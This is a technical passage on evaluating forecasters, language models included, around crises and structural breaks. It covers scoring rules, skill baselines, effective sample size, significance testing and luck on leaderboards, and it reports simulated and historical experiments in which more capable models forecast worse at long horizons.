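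The individual losses show which part of a forecast failed. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used them to trace language models' worst errors to the upper quantiles. It also found that the CRPS and a Brier score at a single threshold can rank the same models in opposite orders, a result covered in the section on simulated worlds. The paper recommends the CRPS, the log score or Brier scores at several high thresholds.

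Five quantiles don't show what the forecaster expects beyond the outermost ones. Two forecasters who both put the 90% quantile at 13 get the same loss at that quantile, even if one thinks 20 clashes are possible and the other thinks 200 are. A crisis test should therefore also include the 95% and 99% quantiles, although checking whether a 99% quantile is accurate requires a large number of outcomes.

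A series measured in millions will also dominate a combined score that includes one measured in tens. Testers can divide each series' CRPS by a typical value or range for that series, but they should calculate that value or range from data before the break. A range that includes the crisis will be larger and will make the crisis errors look smaller. Lee, Merrill and colleagues based most of the scaling values for their simulated cities on each city's history up to the first forecast date.

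### Giving extreme outcomes more weight

A tester who cares most about crises might multiply the score by 20 whenever a crisis happens. This makes the score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a crisis is 5% and states a probability f. The expected weighted Brier score is

0.05 × 20 × (1 − f)² + 0.95 × f²

This is lowest when f is 51%, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% does best by reporting 51%. Lerch and colleagues give the general rule that, when weights depend on the outcome, the forecaster does best by multiplying the believed probability of each outcome by its weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Counting only the crises is the extreme case, which produces the forecaster's dilemma.

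Weights, like rules for choosing test cases, are safe if they depend only on what people knew before the outcome. A tester who thinks errors in a crisis do 50 times as much harm as other errors can give 50 times the weight to every month that a warning indicator flagged in advance.

For numerical forecasts, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed the threshold-weighted CRPS:

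threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight w(z) depends on the threshold z, not on the outcome y. If w(z) is 1 above 14 clashes and 0 below, every month is scored, but only on the probabilities the forecaster gave for counts above 14. The Brier score at each threshold is proper and the weights don't change with the outcome, so the total is proper too.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is the ordinary CRPS applied to a transformed forecast and outcome, according to *Weighted scoring rules* in the documentation for the scoringrules software package. With the weight above, the transformation replaces every number below 14 with 14. The table shows this calculation for three forecasts, using five quantiles as before.

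| Forecast quantiles (10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%) | Month with 11 clashes | Month with 17 clashes | Average if one month in 20 has 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| Wide upper tail: 7, 9, 10, 12, 17 | 0.12 | 1.92 | 0.21 |
| Alarmist: 13, 15, 16, 17, 19 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.17 |

The alarmist forecast scores best in the bad month, but its warnings worsen its score in every calm one. If one month in five were bad instead, the averages would be 0.60, 0.48 and 1.08, and the forecast with the wide upper tail would score best.

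Lerch and colleagues found that the method also corrected the misleading rankings in their examples. With the weight on the largest 5% of outcomes, the "extremist" forecaster scored worse than the ideal one, 0.575 against 0.018. With the weight on low US growth, the model with drifting coefficients and volatility beat the simpler model in forecasts one quarter ahead, 0.052 against 0.062.

The method fails if no outcome in the test passes the threshold. The narrow forecast would then get a perfect score of 0, as would any forecaster who thought a crisis was impossible. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a distribution with frequent extremes. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests using the weighted score increasingly favored a forecast that gave extremes too little probability. The weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at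 identifying the better forecast, and the plain log score sometimes did best.

A tester should fix the threshold in advance, at a level that several outcomes are likely to exceed. The tester should also publish the ordinary CRPS, because the threshold-weighted score ignores everything below the threshold and so doesn't measure how well a forecaster does in normal months.

### Skill relative to a baseline

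All these scores get worse when events are harder to predict. To separate skill from difficulty, a tester can calculate the skill score from the TimeSeek study with any baseline in place of the market price. A skill of 1 is perfect and 0 matches the baseline. When the baseline always states the base rate, the formula is

skill = 1 − Brier score / b(1 − b)

In the test with coin flips and rare events, skill scores make it obvious that one forecaster foresaw every rare event. That forecaster has a skill of 1 on the rare events and 0 on the coin flips, while the other has 0 on the rare events and 0.4 on the coin flips.

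*Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses this ratio for the Brier score but a difference for the log score. The expected log score is the sum of an unavoidable part and a part due to the forecaster's error. Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's on the same questions cancels the unavoidable part.

The tester must score the baseline on the same questions and dates as the forecaster. In the border example, the no-change baseline's average squared error was 8 in calm months and 14 in the six months after the break. A forecaster with an average squared error of 10 over those six months has a skill of 1 − 10/14 = 0.29. If the tester uses the baseline's calm-month score instead, the skill appears to be 1 − 10/8 = −0.25, which wrongly implies that the forecaster did worse than the baseline.

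A base-rate baseline can also use hindsight. In the earlier test with as many crisis months as calm ones, always forecasting 50% scored 0.25, and always forecasting 5%, the long-run rate, scored 0.45. The formula above would use the 50% baseline, although nobody knew beforehand that half the months would contain a crisis. A forecaster who scored 0.30 has a skill of −0.20 against that baseline and 0.34 against the 5% baseline, which is the only fair comparison of the two.

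Lee, Merrill and colleagues report a similar contrast. They asked 24 language models about 940 rare events in simulated cities, and reran the simulation many times to get a close estimate of each event's true probability. All the models exaggerated these risks, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30% when the true average was 1.5%. On a version of the log score, 16 models beat a baseline that used base rates from other cities, but none beat a constant forecast of 5%. The constant forecast had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had selected events with true probabilities of at most 5%.

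A model can also score well on rare events by generally giving low probabilities. In a simulated strategy game, nine of the same models beat the base-rate baseline on rare events. These nine had the lowest forecasts overall, which hurt their scores on more likely events.

The crowd forecast is a harder baseline to beat, but market prices can move a long way in an hour during a crisis, so a tester should use the price from the moment the AI made its forecast. If the AI had news that arrived after the price was recorded, it will wrongly get credit for reacting faster than the market.

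A forecaster can increase its lead over a baseline while its own errors grow, as in the earlier example of the flexible and linear models. An evaluation therefore has to report both the absolute and the relative score.

### What to report

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. If a system beats its rivals on all three, they also suggest measuring how much useful information it adds, for example through its profits on a prediction market. A test at structural breaks should also include numerical outcomes and baselines.

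| What to report | For which questions | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Yes-or-no questions, separately for calm windows, each phase of an episode and each range of base rates | Differences between very small probabilities |
| Log score, with limits at both ends and a list of the largest penalties | The same groups | Differences beyond the limits; one event or one wrong answer can decide the result |
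| Calibration | All yes-or-no questions, grouped by forecast | Whether the forecaster can tell dangerous periods from safe ones |
| CRPS and the pinball loss for each quantile | Numerical questions, separately for calm windows and each phase | Beliefs beyond the outermost quantiles |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | Numerical questions from all periods, including near misses | Errors below the threshold; false confidence if no outcome passes it |
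| Skill relative to the no-change baseline and the crowd | The same questions and dates as the forecaster | How large the errors were |

Comparing these scores can help explain a forecaster's performance. If a forecaster beats a rival on the Brier score but loses on the log score, the tester should check whether it gave a near-zero probability to an event that then happened. If it wins on the CRPS but loses on the threshold-weighted version, its advantage comes from ordinary outcomes. A forecaster with good calibration but no skill relative to the base rate has probably done little more than repeat that rate.

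## Telling skill from luck when crises are few

A forecaster can beat a rival on all of these scores by luck. Asking more questions usually reduces the role of luck, but it helps much less in a crisis. A forecaster who correctly guesses that a government will rescue a failing bank may do well on 50 questions about share prices, interest rates and layoffs because of that one guess.

### How many questions a crisis is worth

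Statisticians measure this problem with the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the related ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of questions, m is the number in each episode, and r is the correlation between questions in the same episode. If r is 0, every question counts separately, and if r is 1, each episode counts as one question. When a tester compares two forecasters, r is the correlation between the differences in their scores on questions in the same episode.

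If a test has 200 questions, 50 from each of four episodes, and the within-episode correlation r is 0.2, the number of questions must be divided by 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 200 questions therefore provide about as much information as 19 independent ones.

| Episodes | Questions in each | Total questions | Effective sample size if r is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 19 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 20 |
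| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 |

Asking ten times as many questions about the same four crises barely increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed the number of crises divided by r, or 20 here. Spreading the original 200 questions over 20 crises nearly quadruples the effective sample size.

Even a small correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgments, had 8,387 observations of 63 items. The correlation between observations of the same item was only 0.066, but it reduced the effective sample size to about 870.

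A tester with four episodes can't estimate r precisely, so trying several values is safer. The 200 questions are equivalent to about 58 independent ones if r is 0.05 and about eight if r is 0.5.

### Confidence intervals from four episodes

Treating related observations as independent makes results look too precise. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each episode. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, includes this calculation for that reason. But the standard formulas work well only with dozens of episodes.

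Suppose forecaster B's Brier score is better than A's by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.12 in three episodes and worse by 0.02 in a fourth. B's average lead is 0.065, with a standard error of 0.031. With only four episodes, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side, from −0.03 to 0.16. It includes zero, so B may be no better than A. Using the familiar multiplier of 1.96, which suits large samples, would give an interval from 0.004 to 0.126 and wrongly exclude zero. Even the wider interval is valid only if leads across episodes follow a bell curve, and four episodes are too few to check that.

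Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem. In this method, the tester repeatedly draws episodes at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and measures how much the average lead varies. Four episodes give only 35 different combinations, and the resulting confidence intervals tend to be too narrow.

### How many questions it takes to see a difference

Before running a test, a tester can calculate its power, the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size. Suppose a type of event happens 10% of the time. One forecaster always says 10% and another always says 5%. The table shows the accurate forecaster's lead on each question.

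| Lead of the forecaster who says 10% | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| If the event happens | 0.0925 | 0.693 |
| If it does not | −0.0075 | −0.054 |
| Average | 0.0025 | 0.021 |
| Standard deviation | 0.030 | 0.224 |
| Independent questions needed | About 1,100 | About 900 |

The last row is for 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. It comes from the formula

questions needed = (2.8 × standard deviation / average lead)²

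The event doesn't happen in nine questions out of ten, and on those the less accurate forecaster scores better. The accurate forecaster's advantage comes entirely from the rare events, so the test has to include about a hundred of them.

These figures assume independent questions. If each crisis supplies 50 questions with an r of 0.2, it is worth about 4.6 independent questions, so the test would need 200 to 240 crises. No historical record of major crises is that long. Large errors are much easier to detect. About 31 independent questions, or seven such crises, are enough to distinguish a forecaster who says 40% when the true rate is 10% from an accurate one. A crisis test can therefore identify an alarmist, but it can't rank two sensible forecasters whose probabilities differ by a few points.

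It is also hard to show that a system beats the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the variance of the difference between two Brier scores on one question:

variance = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

Here q is the event's true probability, b is the market price and p is the system's forecast. A system that copies the market always has a lead of zero, with zero variance, so its results can't be used to measure its skill. For a system that typically differs from the market by 15 points on toss-up questions, they calculate that detecting a lead of 0.02 takes about 350 questions and a lead of 0.01 about 1,400. They use a one-sided test, which needs fewer questions than a two-sided one.

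Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated a tournament of about 350 questions. Three simulated systems used information about the true probabilities and beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically significant. They consider it reasonable to assume that markets on varied topics are independent, but this assumption would not be reasonable for markets that all depend on one crisis.

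### Counting wins by episode

The sign test avoids assumptions about the size or spread of the leads. The tester records which forecaster did better in each episode, then calculates how likely such a lopsided record would be if the two were equally likely to win.

If one forecaster wins all six independent episodes, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03. Winning five of five gives 0.06 and four of four gives 0.13, so this test cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than six episodes. A forecaster with one loss needs eight wins in nine episodes to reach it.

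The sign test ignores the size of each win, which makes it weak at detecting skill. A forecaster with an 80% chance of winning each episode has only a 26% chance of winning six in a row. The test is still useful because it is simple enough for anyone to see what a claim of superiority depends on. The tester has to count wins by episode, since the less accurate forecaster in the table above would win 90% of individual questions.

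### Leads that depend on the period

Economists have more powerful tests for comparing two forecasters who make predictions every week or month for years. All of these tests start with the difference between the forecasters' errors in each period. If a period has many questions, the tester should first average each forecaster's errors across them.

| Test | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
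| Diebold and Mariano (1995) | Whether the average difference is zero | Opposite leads can cancel out |
| Giacomini and White (2006), conditional version | Whether information available beforehand predicts who will do better | The tester has to choose the right information |
| Giacomini and Rossi (2010), fluctuation test | Whether either forecaster led during some part of the record | It can miss very short episodes |

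**The Diebold and Mariano test** divides the average difference by its standard error. Written out, the statistic is

√T × average difference / σ

where T is the number of periods and σ is the standard deviation of the differences, adjusted because neighboring periods tend to be similar. In a long record, a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose A's Brier score is better by 0.01 in each of 80 ordinary months, and B's is better by 0.04 in each of 20 months that a warning indicator flagged. The average difference over all 100 months is zero, so the test detects no difference, although the choice between A and B clearly matters.

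**The conditional Giacomini and White test** can detect this pattern by checking whether the warning indicator, or any other information available when the forecasts were made, predicts the difference in errors. Here it does, so a user could rely on A in ordinary months and switch to B when the indicator gives a warning. Sorting months by whether a crisis followed would instead bring back the forecaster's dilemma. If all 20 flagged months belong to one or two crises, the evidence is much weaker than 20 months would suggest.

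**The fluctuation test** is for cases where one forecaster's lead over another changes over time without a known cause. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed measuring the relative performance of two forecasters locally instead of over the whole record. The tester calculates the Diebold and Mariano statistic in a window that moves through the record, then takes the largest value. Searching many windows makes a large value more likely by chance, so the threshold is higher than for a single test, at about 3.0 when the window covers 30% of the record. They also proposed a one-time reversal test, which checks for a single large switch in the lead and estimates when it happened.

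Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives an example from the pound-dollar exchange rate. Over the whole record, a no-change forecast and one based on interest rates had almost the same average squared error, 0.0245 and 0.0249. The fluctuation test showed that the interest-rate forecast had been better in the mid-1980s but not afterward.

The same cancellation can hide a single forecaster's bias. Rossi reports that the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for much of the period since. A standard test over the full record found no bias, with a p-value of 0.81, because the errors offset each other. A version of the test that used moving windows rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

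### Why a large crisis can hide a lead

The Diebold and Mariano test and the fluctuation test can both fail when a break is short and severe. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) compares professional forecasters' estimates of current US output with a naive forecast of no growth. From 2000 to 2019, the professionals' typical error was 22% of the naive forecast's, and the Diebold and Mariano statistic was −7.27, where a negative value favors the professionals. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 reduced their relative error to 16%, but the statistic weakened to −1.92 and was no longer significant.

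The professionals' lead in the pandemic was so large that it increased the standard deviation more than the average. Suppose the difference in one period is D and the others are close to zero. The average is then D/T and the standard deviation is about D/√T, which gives

√T × (D/T) / (D/√T) = 1

However large D becomes, the statistic stays near 1 and never reaches 2.

Iacone and colleagues recommend two alternatives. If the tester knows when the crisis occurred, the S test compares the difference in that period with the range seen in normal periods. If the date is unknown, the MAX procedure checks whether the largest difference in a later period exceeds the largest in an earlier, stable one. They simulated 80 periods in which one forecaster's information became much less reliable in the last period only. At the largest shock they tried, the S test detected the change 67% of the time and MAX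 61%, compared with 3% for the Diebold-Mariano test and 2% for the fluctuation test.

Both alternatives show that the gap in a crisis was unusual, but one crisis can't show that the same forecaster will do better in the next. Iacone and colleagues advise leaving brief, extreme periods out of the pooled comparison. That makes sense for judging ordinary performance, but a test of behavior at breaks should report those periods separately because they are what it is meant to measure.

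### Betting on one hidden event

So far, the two forecasters have been chosen in advance. A leaderboard adds another source of luck, because readers look mainly at whoever came first.

Paleka and colleagues use a simple example to show how a gambler can win. Someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, every question in the test has a 2/3 chance of resolving Yes, and if it lands tails, every question has a 1/3 chance. One forecaster bets on heads and always says 67%. Another bets on tails and always says 33%. A third admits it doesn't know and always says 50%. The table gives their expected log scores per question, where lower is better.

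| Forecaster | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 67% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Always 33% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but will almost never win a long test, because one of the gamblers will have guessed the coin correctly. Adding questions makes this outcome more certain. In a real test, the hidden coin could be an election, a ceasefire or a decision to rescue a bank.

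Even without deliberate gambling, if developers enter many models with different built-in assumptions, the leader will often be one whose assumption happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models bet consistently enough across questions for this to happen. People do, and Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning.

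Distorting answers can improve a forecaster's chance of ranking near the top even when the questions are unrelated. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question contest between a forecaster who knew the true distributions and 30 less accurate rivals. That forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five answers. The benefit of distorting one answer was considerably smaller in contests with more than about ten questions. But a test with 200 questions about four crises may behave more like a contest with a handful of questions.

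Judging forecasters on a few crises also favors the overconfident. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out that a forecaster who is rightly less confident than the crowd usually looks worse on a small set of questions. Suppose the crowd gives each of ten possible crises a 1% chance, and the true chance is 5%. There is a 60% probability that none of the ten happens, and the crowd then scores better than a forecaster who correctly said 5%. Counting top-ten finishes also favors overconfident forecasters, because it rewards their lucky runs and ignores their bad ones.

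### When hundreds of systems enter

Luck matters more as the number of entrants grows. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate entrants never won. Their answers were nearly identical, so their scores were too. The less accurate entrants' answers varied more, and a few happened to err in the right direction on most questions.

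Comparisons between two entrants were more reliable. An entrant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time. The paradox also faded when even the best entrants made sizable errors. Aldous acknowledges that the simulation treats errors as independent, whereas real forecasters share evidence and tend to err together. He also cites research in which superforecasters, selected for their results in one year, remained accurate in later years. Tournaments can therefore identify skill, but repeated success is much better evidence of it than a single win.

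Dominus's August 2026 analysis of 527 ForecastBench entries shows how hard it is to tell skill from luck among machine forecasters. If every entry were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would seem significantly better by chance at a 2.5% cutoff. But most entries were clearly worse than the market, leaving 90 that might have matched it. About two of those would pass by chance, and two did: Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

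Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which here limits the expected share of a tester's claims that are false to 5%. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/527. The smallest is therefore compared with about 0.0001, and a p-value of 0.004 would be small enough only if at least 43 entries had done that well. After this correction, no entry counted as having beaten the market.

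Dominus argues that it is still fair to consider the two uncorrected results, because others had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who earned their reputation in earlier contests. But Cassi's system became prominent because of its results on the same leaderboard, so the argument is less convincing there, and new questions would be a better test.

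The uncorrected p-values may also be too small, because Dominus resampled individual questions as if they were independent. The superforecasters' 57 resolved questions all date from one day, and a correlation of only 0.01 between them would widen the confidence interval by about 25%, enough to include zero. The true correlation may be lower than that, since the questions cover many subjects.

Some entries may still have an edge over the market. A small edge would be hard to detect with the available questions, and the correction makes it harder. But a high rank on this leaderboard is not enough to establish that an entry has an edge.

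### Designing a test that limits luck

The most direct protection against a lucky bet is to test forecasters over separate periods, as Paleka and colleagues recommend. These periods need different as-of dates, not just different resolution dates, because one election can affect outcomes for years. A forecaster who bets on a coin flip in each of four periods has a one in 16 chance of being right every time. If 100 entrants do this, about six will have perfect records, so the tester also has to correct for the number of entrants.

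That correction has to cover every comparison the tester made. *evalci* applies it to all pairs of models, including those the user doesn't report. It offers Benjamini–Hochberg and the stricter Holm method, which limits the chance of making even one false claim. A tester who uses bootstrapping also needs enough resamples. Dominus's 2,000 resamples could not produce a p-value below 0.0005, and the strictest corrections needed smaller values.

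Pre-registration means publishing the whole plan before seeing any results. Besides the episodes and the rule for selecting them, the plan should specify:

- the forecasters, including the exact version of each system
- one main score and one main comparison
- the statistical test and any correction for multiple comparisons
- when the test will end

A tester with six scores, four phases and five subjects who hasn't planned which comparisons to make has 120 chances to find a favorable result. Unplanned comparisons are still worth reporting, but as ideas to check on new episodes.

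Pooling across domains is the quickest way to get more episodes. A tester can calculate the lead in each epidemic, war and bank run, then average those leads so that each episode counts equally. In the earlier example, B led A by 0.065 on average over four episodes. If that were the true lead and the spread stayed the same, about ten episodes would give 80% power. Pooling assumes that the average is meaningful, but a system may forecast epidemics well and bank runs poorly, so the tester should also publish the lead for each episode.

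Finally, a report that finds no significant difference should state how large a difference the test could have detected. With a reasonably large sample, a two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put the bots' deficit at 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. This implies that the contest could reliably have detected only a gap of about five points or more. A five-point gap is roughly what would result if professionals gave the true outcome a probability of 60% and bots gave it 57%.

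*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested whether language models' biases had spread to human forecasters. With 179 questions, the study could reliably detect an effect of 0.063 or larger, but the estimate was only 0.023. The paper suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect an effect that small. Its standard error implies closer to 1,300, because detecting an effect about a third as large takes roughly seven times as many questions.

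In the four-episode comparison of A and B, the smallest lead the test could reliably have detected is about 0.13, twice the observed lead. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that A and B are equally good in a crisis.

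## Testing on simulated worlds and planted breaks

Too few crises have occurred in history for a precise test, but a computer can simulate as many as a tester wants. Nobody has written about the future of a newly generated world, so a language model can't have memorized it. The tester can also plant a break at a chosen moment. Alexander points out that in strategy games it is possible to reload a saved game, change one thing and play on.

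Replays also remove much of the luck from scoring. In the real world, it takes about 1,100 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 10% from one who says 5%, because each event either happens or doesn't. If an event happens in 10% of 1,000 replays of a simulated world, the tester can compare both forecasts with that figure directly. But it is hard to know whether a result from a simulated world applies anywhere else.

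### ForecastBench-Sim

The best-developed test of this kind is ForecastBench-Sim, from the institute that runs ForecastBench. Lee and colleagues built the June 2026 version on Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Several civilizations, all played by the game's own software, build cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. The researchers pause each game at turn 60 and convert its state into a written report of roughly 300 lines. The report contains a log of events and tables showing each civilization's treasury, cities, territory and technologies every five turns.

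Language models read the report and forecast what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. Some questions are yes-or-no, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities. For others, the models forecast the number of cities as five quantiles.

The researchers also asked about turn 60 itself, to check that the models could read the report. The nine models with complete results made almost no mistakes, so misreading doesn't explain their forecasting errors. Their average error, measured by CRPS and scaled to make different quantities comparable, was nearly five times as high for forecasts 210 turns ahead as for those 30 turns ahead. Ten people tried 24 of the numerical questions and did about as well as someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers, but the trial was too small to provide a human baseline.

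### Stronger models with worse forecasts

In May 2026, Merrill and colleagues used Freeciv games to test whether more capable models forecast better. They ranked models by capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, and compared that ranking with the models' ranking as forecasters. A rank correlation of +1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean they were exactly reversed.

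At 30 turns, stronger models generally made better numerical forecasts (correlation +0.67 across 28 models). At 210 turns, they generally made worse ones (correlation −0.42, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). On matched yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, stronger models did better (correlation +0.45 across 27 models).

The correlation stayed negative when each company's models were left out in turn, ranging from −0.35 to −0.53, although two of the seven correlations were no longer significant. Keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families gave a correlation of −0.68.

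It did depend heavily on what the models were forecasting:

| Quantity, 210 turns ahead | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Treasury | −0.46 |
| Territory | −0.36 |
| Population | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | −0.10 |
| Overall score | +0.12 |
| Number of technologies | +0.22 |

The four quantities with negative correlations are the ones that often fall during a game. The paper's main text gives a 1/64 probability that the signs would split exactly this way by chance. The appendix does not rely on that figure, because all six quantities come from the same games and their errors tend to move together, which makes such a split more likely. Only the treasury result is significant by itself. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of games. The combined correlation for the other three quantities with negative correlations is −0.26, which could be due to chance.

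### How the two scores can disagree

Merrill and colleagues traced the problem to the 90% quantile. For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and accuracy at that quantile fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210. Accuracy at the 10% quantile had little relation to capability at any forecast distance. Stronger models detected growth and raised their upper quantiles to match, but their lower quantiles were about the same as those of weaker models.

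A yes-or-no score can miss this. Suppose a treasury ends at 600 gold in half of all games and at 200 in the other half, and the question is whether it will exceed 400.

| Forecaster | Chance of more than 400 | 90% quantile | Average Brier score | Average pinball loss at the 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 500 | 0.34 | 60 |
| Follows growth | 50% | 5,000 | 0.25 | 460 |

The forecaster that follows growth gives the right probability for the yes-or-no question and has the better Brier score. But its 90% quantile is far too high, and the pinball loss increases with every extra unit of gold. The Brier score at 400 is the same whether the forecaster's upper quantile is 700 or 7 million.

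The researchers found the same disagreement when they converted the models' numerical forecasts into yes-or-no ones. On the four quantities that often fall, the correlation was +0.50 for the Brier score and −0.51 for the CRPS. The reversal therefore comes from the scoring rule, not from how the questions were asked.

Upper quantiles in Freeciv were usually too low. At 210 turns, only 61% of outcomes fell below the models' 90% quantiles, and stronger models came closer to 90%. This finding seems to contradict the main result, but the example helps explain it. In the example, the cautious forecaster's quantile covers half the outcomes and the other forecaster's covers all of them. A forecaster who raises an upper quantile much too far can improve its coverage and still increase the average loss.

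Brier scores at several high thresholds, the alternative Merrill and colleagues recommend, may miss the problem unless the thresholds are very high. The team tried nine thresholds on measles epidemics, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and stronger models had better Brier scores at every one. Since the CRPS covers every threshold, the stronger models must have lost most of their accuracy at case counts above almost anything that occurred, which a tester who chooses thresholds from past data would miss.

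### Epidemics, straight lines and Llama

The Freeciv results could have come from the fast growth, the later fall or something peculiar to the game, so Merrill and colleagues generated 50 epidemics using the SIR model, a standard set of equations in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. The language models saw 60 days of rising infections as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.62).

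For comparison, the researchers made series that rose in a straight line, dropped suddenly and then resumed their rise. The correlation was +0.61 for these series and +0.70 when the drop was permanent. An appendix describes the first result as null, which conflicts with the main text, but stronger models didn't do worse according to either account. A crash alone therefore doesn't seem to put them at a disadvantage.

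The researchers did not test series in which growth kept accelerating and never reversed. They argue that such a test would add little, because they would expect it to show no effect. But stronger models might do much better on those series, since following the growth would be correct. Without that test, it is hard to tell whether these models extrapolate badly or extrapolate reasonably but were tested only on series designed to make that fail.

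The epidemics are also a weaker test of structural breaks than they seem, because an SIR epidemic declines without any intervention once it runs short of susceptible people. In each one, a public health intervention cuts transmission by 30% to 70% on a random day between 70 and 149. But with every parameter at the middle of its range, daily infections peak around day 67, so in a typical series they start to fall before the intervention changes the process.

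Comparing models from different companies also doesn't show which aspect of capability matters. To address this, Merrill and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes (70 billion and 405 billion parameters), each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each of the four versions continued 100 new epidemic series ten times each. The table shows results for 210 days ahead.

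| Model size | Median CRPS before post-training | Median CRPS after it | Series on which post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the larger post-trained version did worst. On straight-line series, post-training made no forecast ten times worse at either size. The comparison is useful evidence because the four versions are closely related. But the straight-line series had no crash, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accelerating growth from that of the reversal. Post-training also combines several steps, and the experiment doesn't show which of them made the forecasts worse.

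After post-training, the larger model's mean CRPS was about 10⁵⁴, a physically meaningless number caused by a few runaway forecasts. The main experiments also rank models by similar averages, so a model could rank last because it is usually worse or because it sometimes produces an absurd forecast. Testers should report the median and the share of extreme misses alongside the mean.

### Real epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

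Merrill and colleagues then repeated the test on historical data, again using numbers without labels. All the correlations in the table are for the CRPS.

| Data | What it covers | How far ahead | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices | 19 US metropolitan areas, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | 12 episodes in 10 countries | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
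| Measles cases | 1,339 state-seasons, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles cases | The same | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Influenza | 50 US regional seasons | All horizons combined | +0.14 |

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth was known to have reversed. They acknowledge that this selection makes it impossible to say how often models would fail in ordinary use. The selection also creates the forecaster's dilemma, since a test made up only of reversals favors anyone who predicts a reversal.

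The measles data avoid most of this problem. They include every US state and season before the vaccine that had enough weekly records and a peak above 50 cases, whether the epidemic was severe or mild. Each forecast used 12 weeks of data, from the late-summer low into the rise. The correlation was clearly positive two weeks ahead, crossed zero at about eight weeks and was negative from 12 weeks on. At 20 weeks, its 95% interval runs from −0.69 to −0.03, so the negative correlation is only just significant. These seasons also aren't strictly structural breaks, because measles rose and fell every year.

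Influenza is the main exception. This result fits the researchers' prediction that the effect would appear only where growth was explosive enough, since even the most explosive historical flu epidemics overshot far less than severe measles outbreaks. But with 27 models, an estimate of +0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to +0.5, so it doesn't rule out a weak version of the same problem.

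### Telling the model what the numbers are

People rarely ask for a forecast of unlabeled numbers, so the researchers also tested labeled data. Adding the country and start date to the COVID-19 prompts changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Labeling the house-price series also made the correlation positive, but labeling the hyperinflation data made no difference.

The COVID-19 result could be due to knowledge of the subject or to leakage, since a model that knows the country and date may remember how the epidemic went there. The measles data better separate the two explanations, because the researchers told the models only that the series showed a communicable disease, without naming the disease, state or year. At 20 weeks, this information changed the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. General knowledge therefore seems to remove much of the stronger models' disadvantage without giving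 them an advantage.

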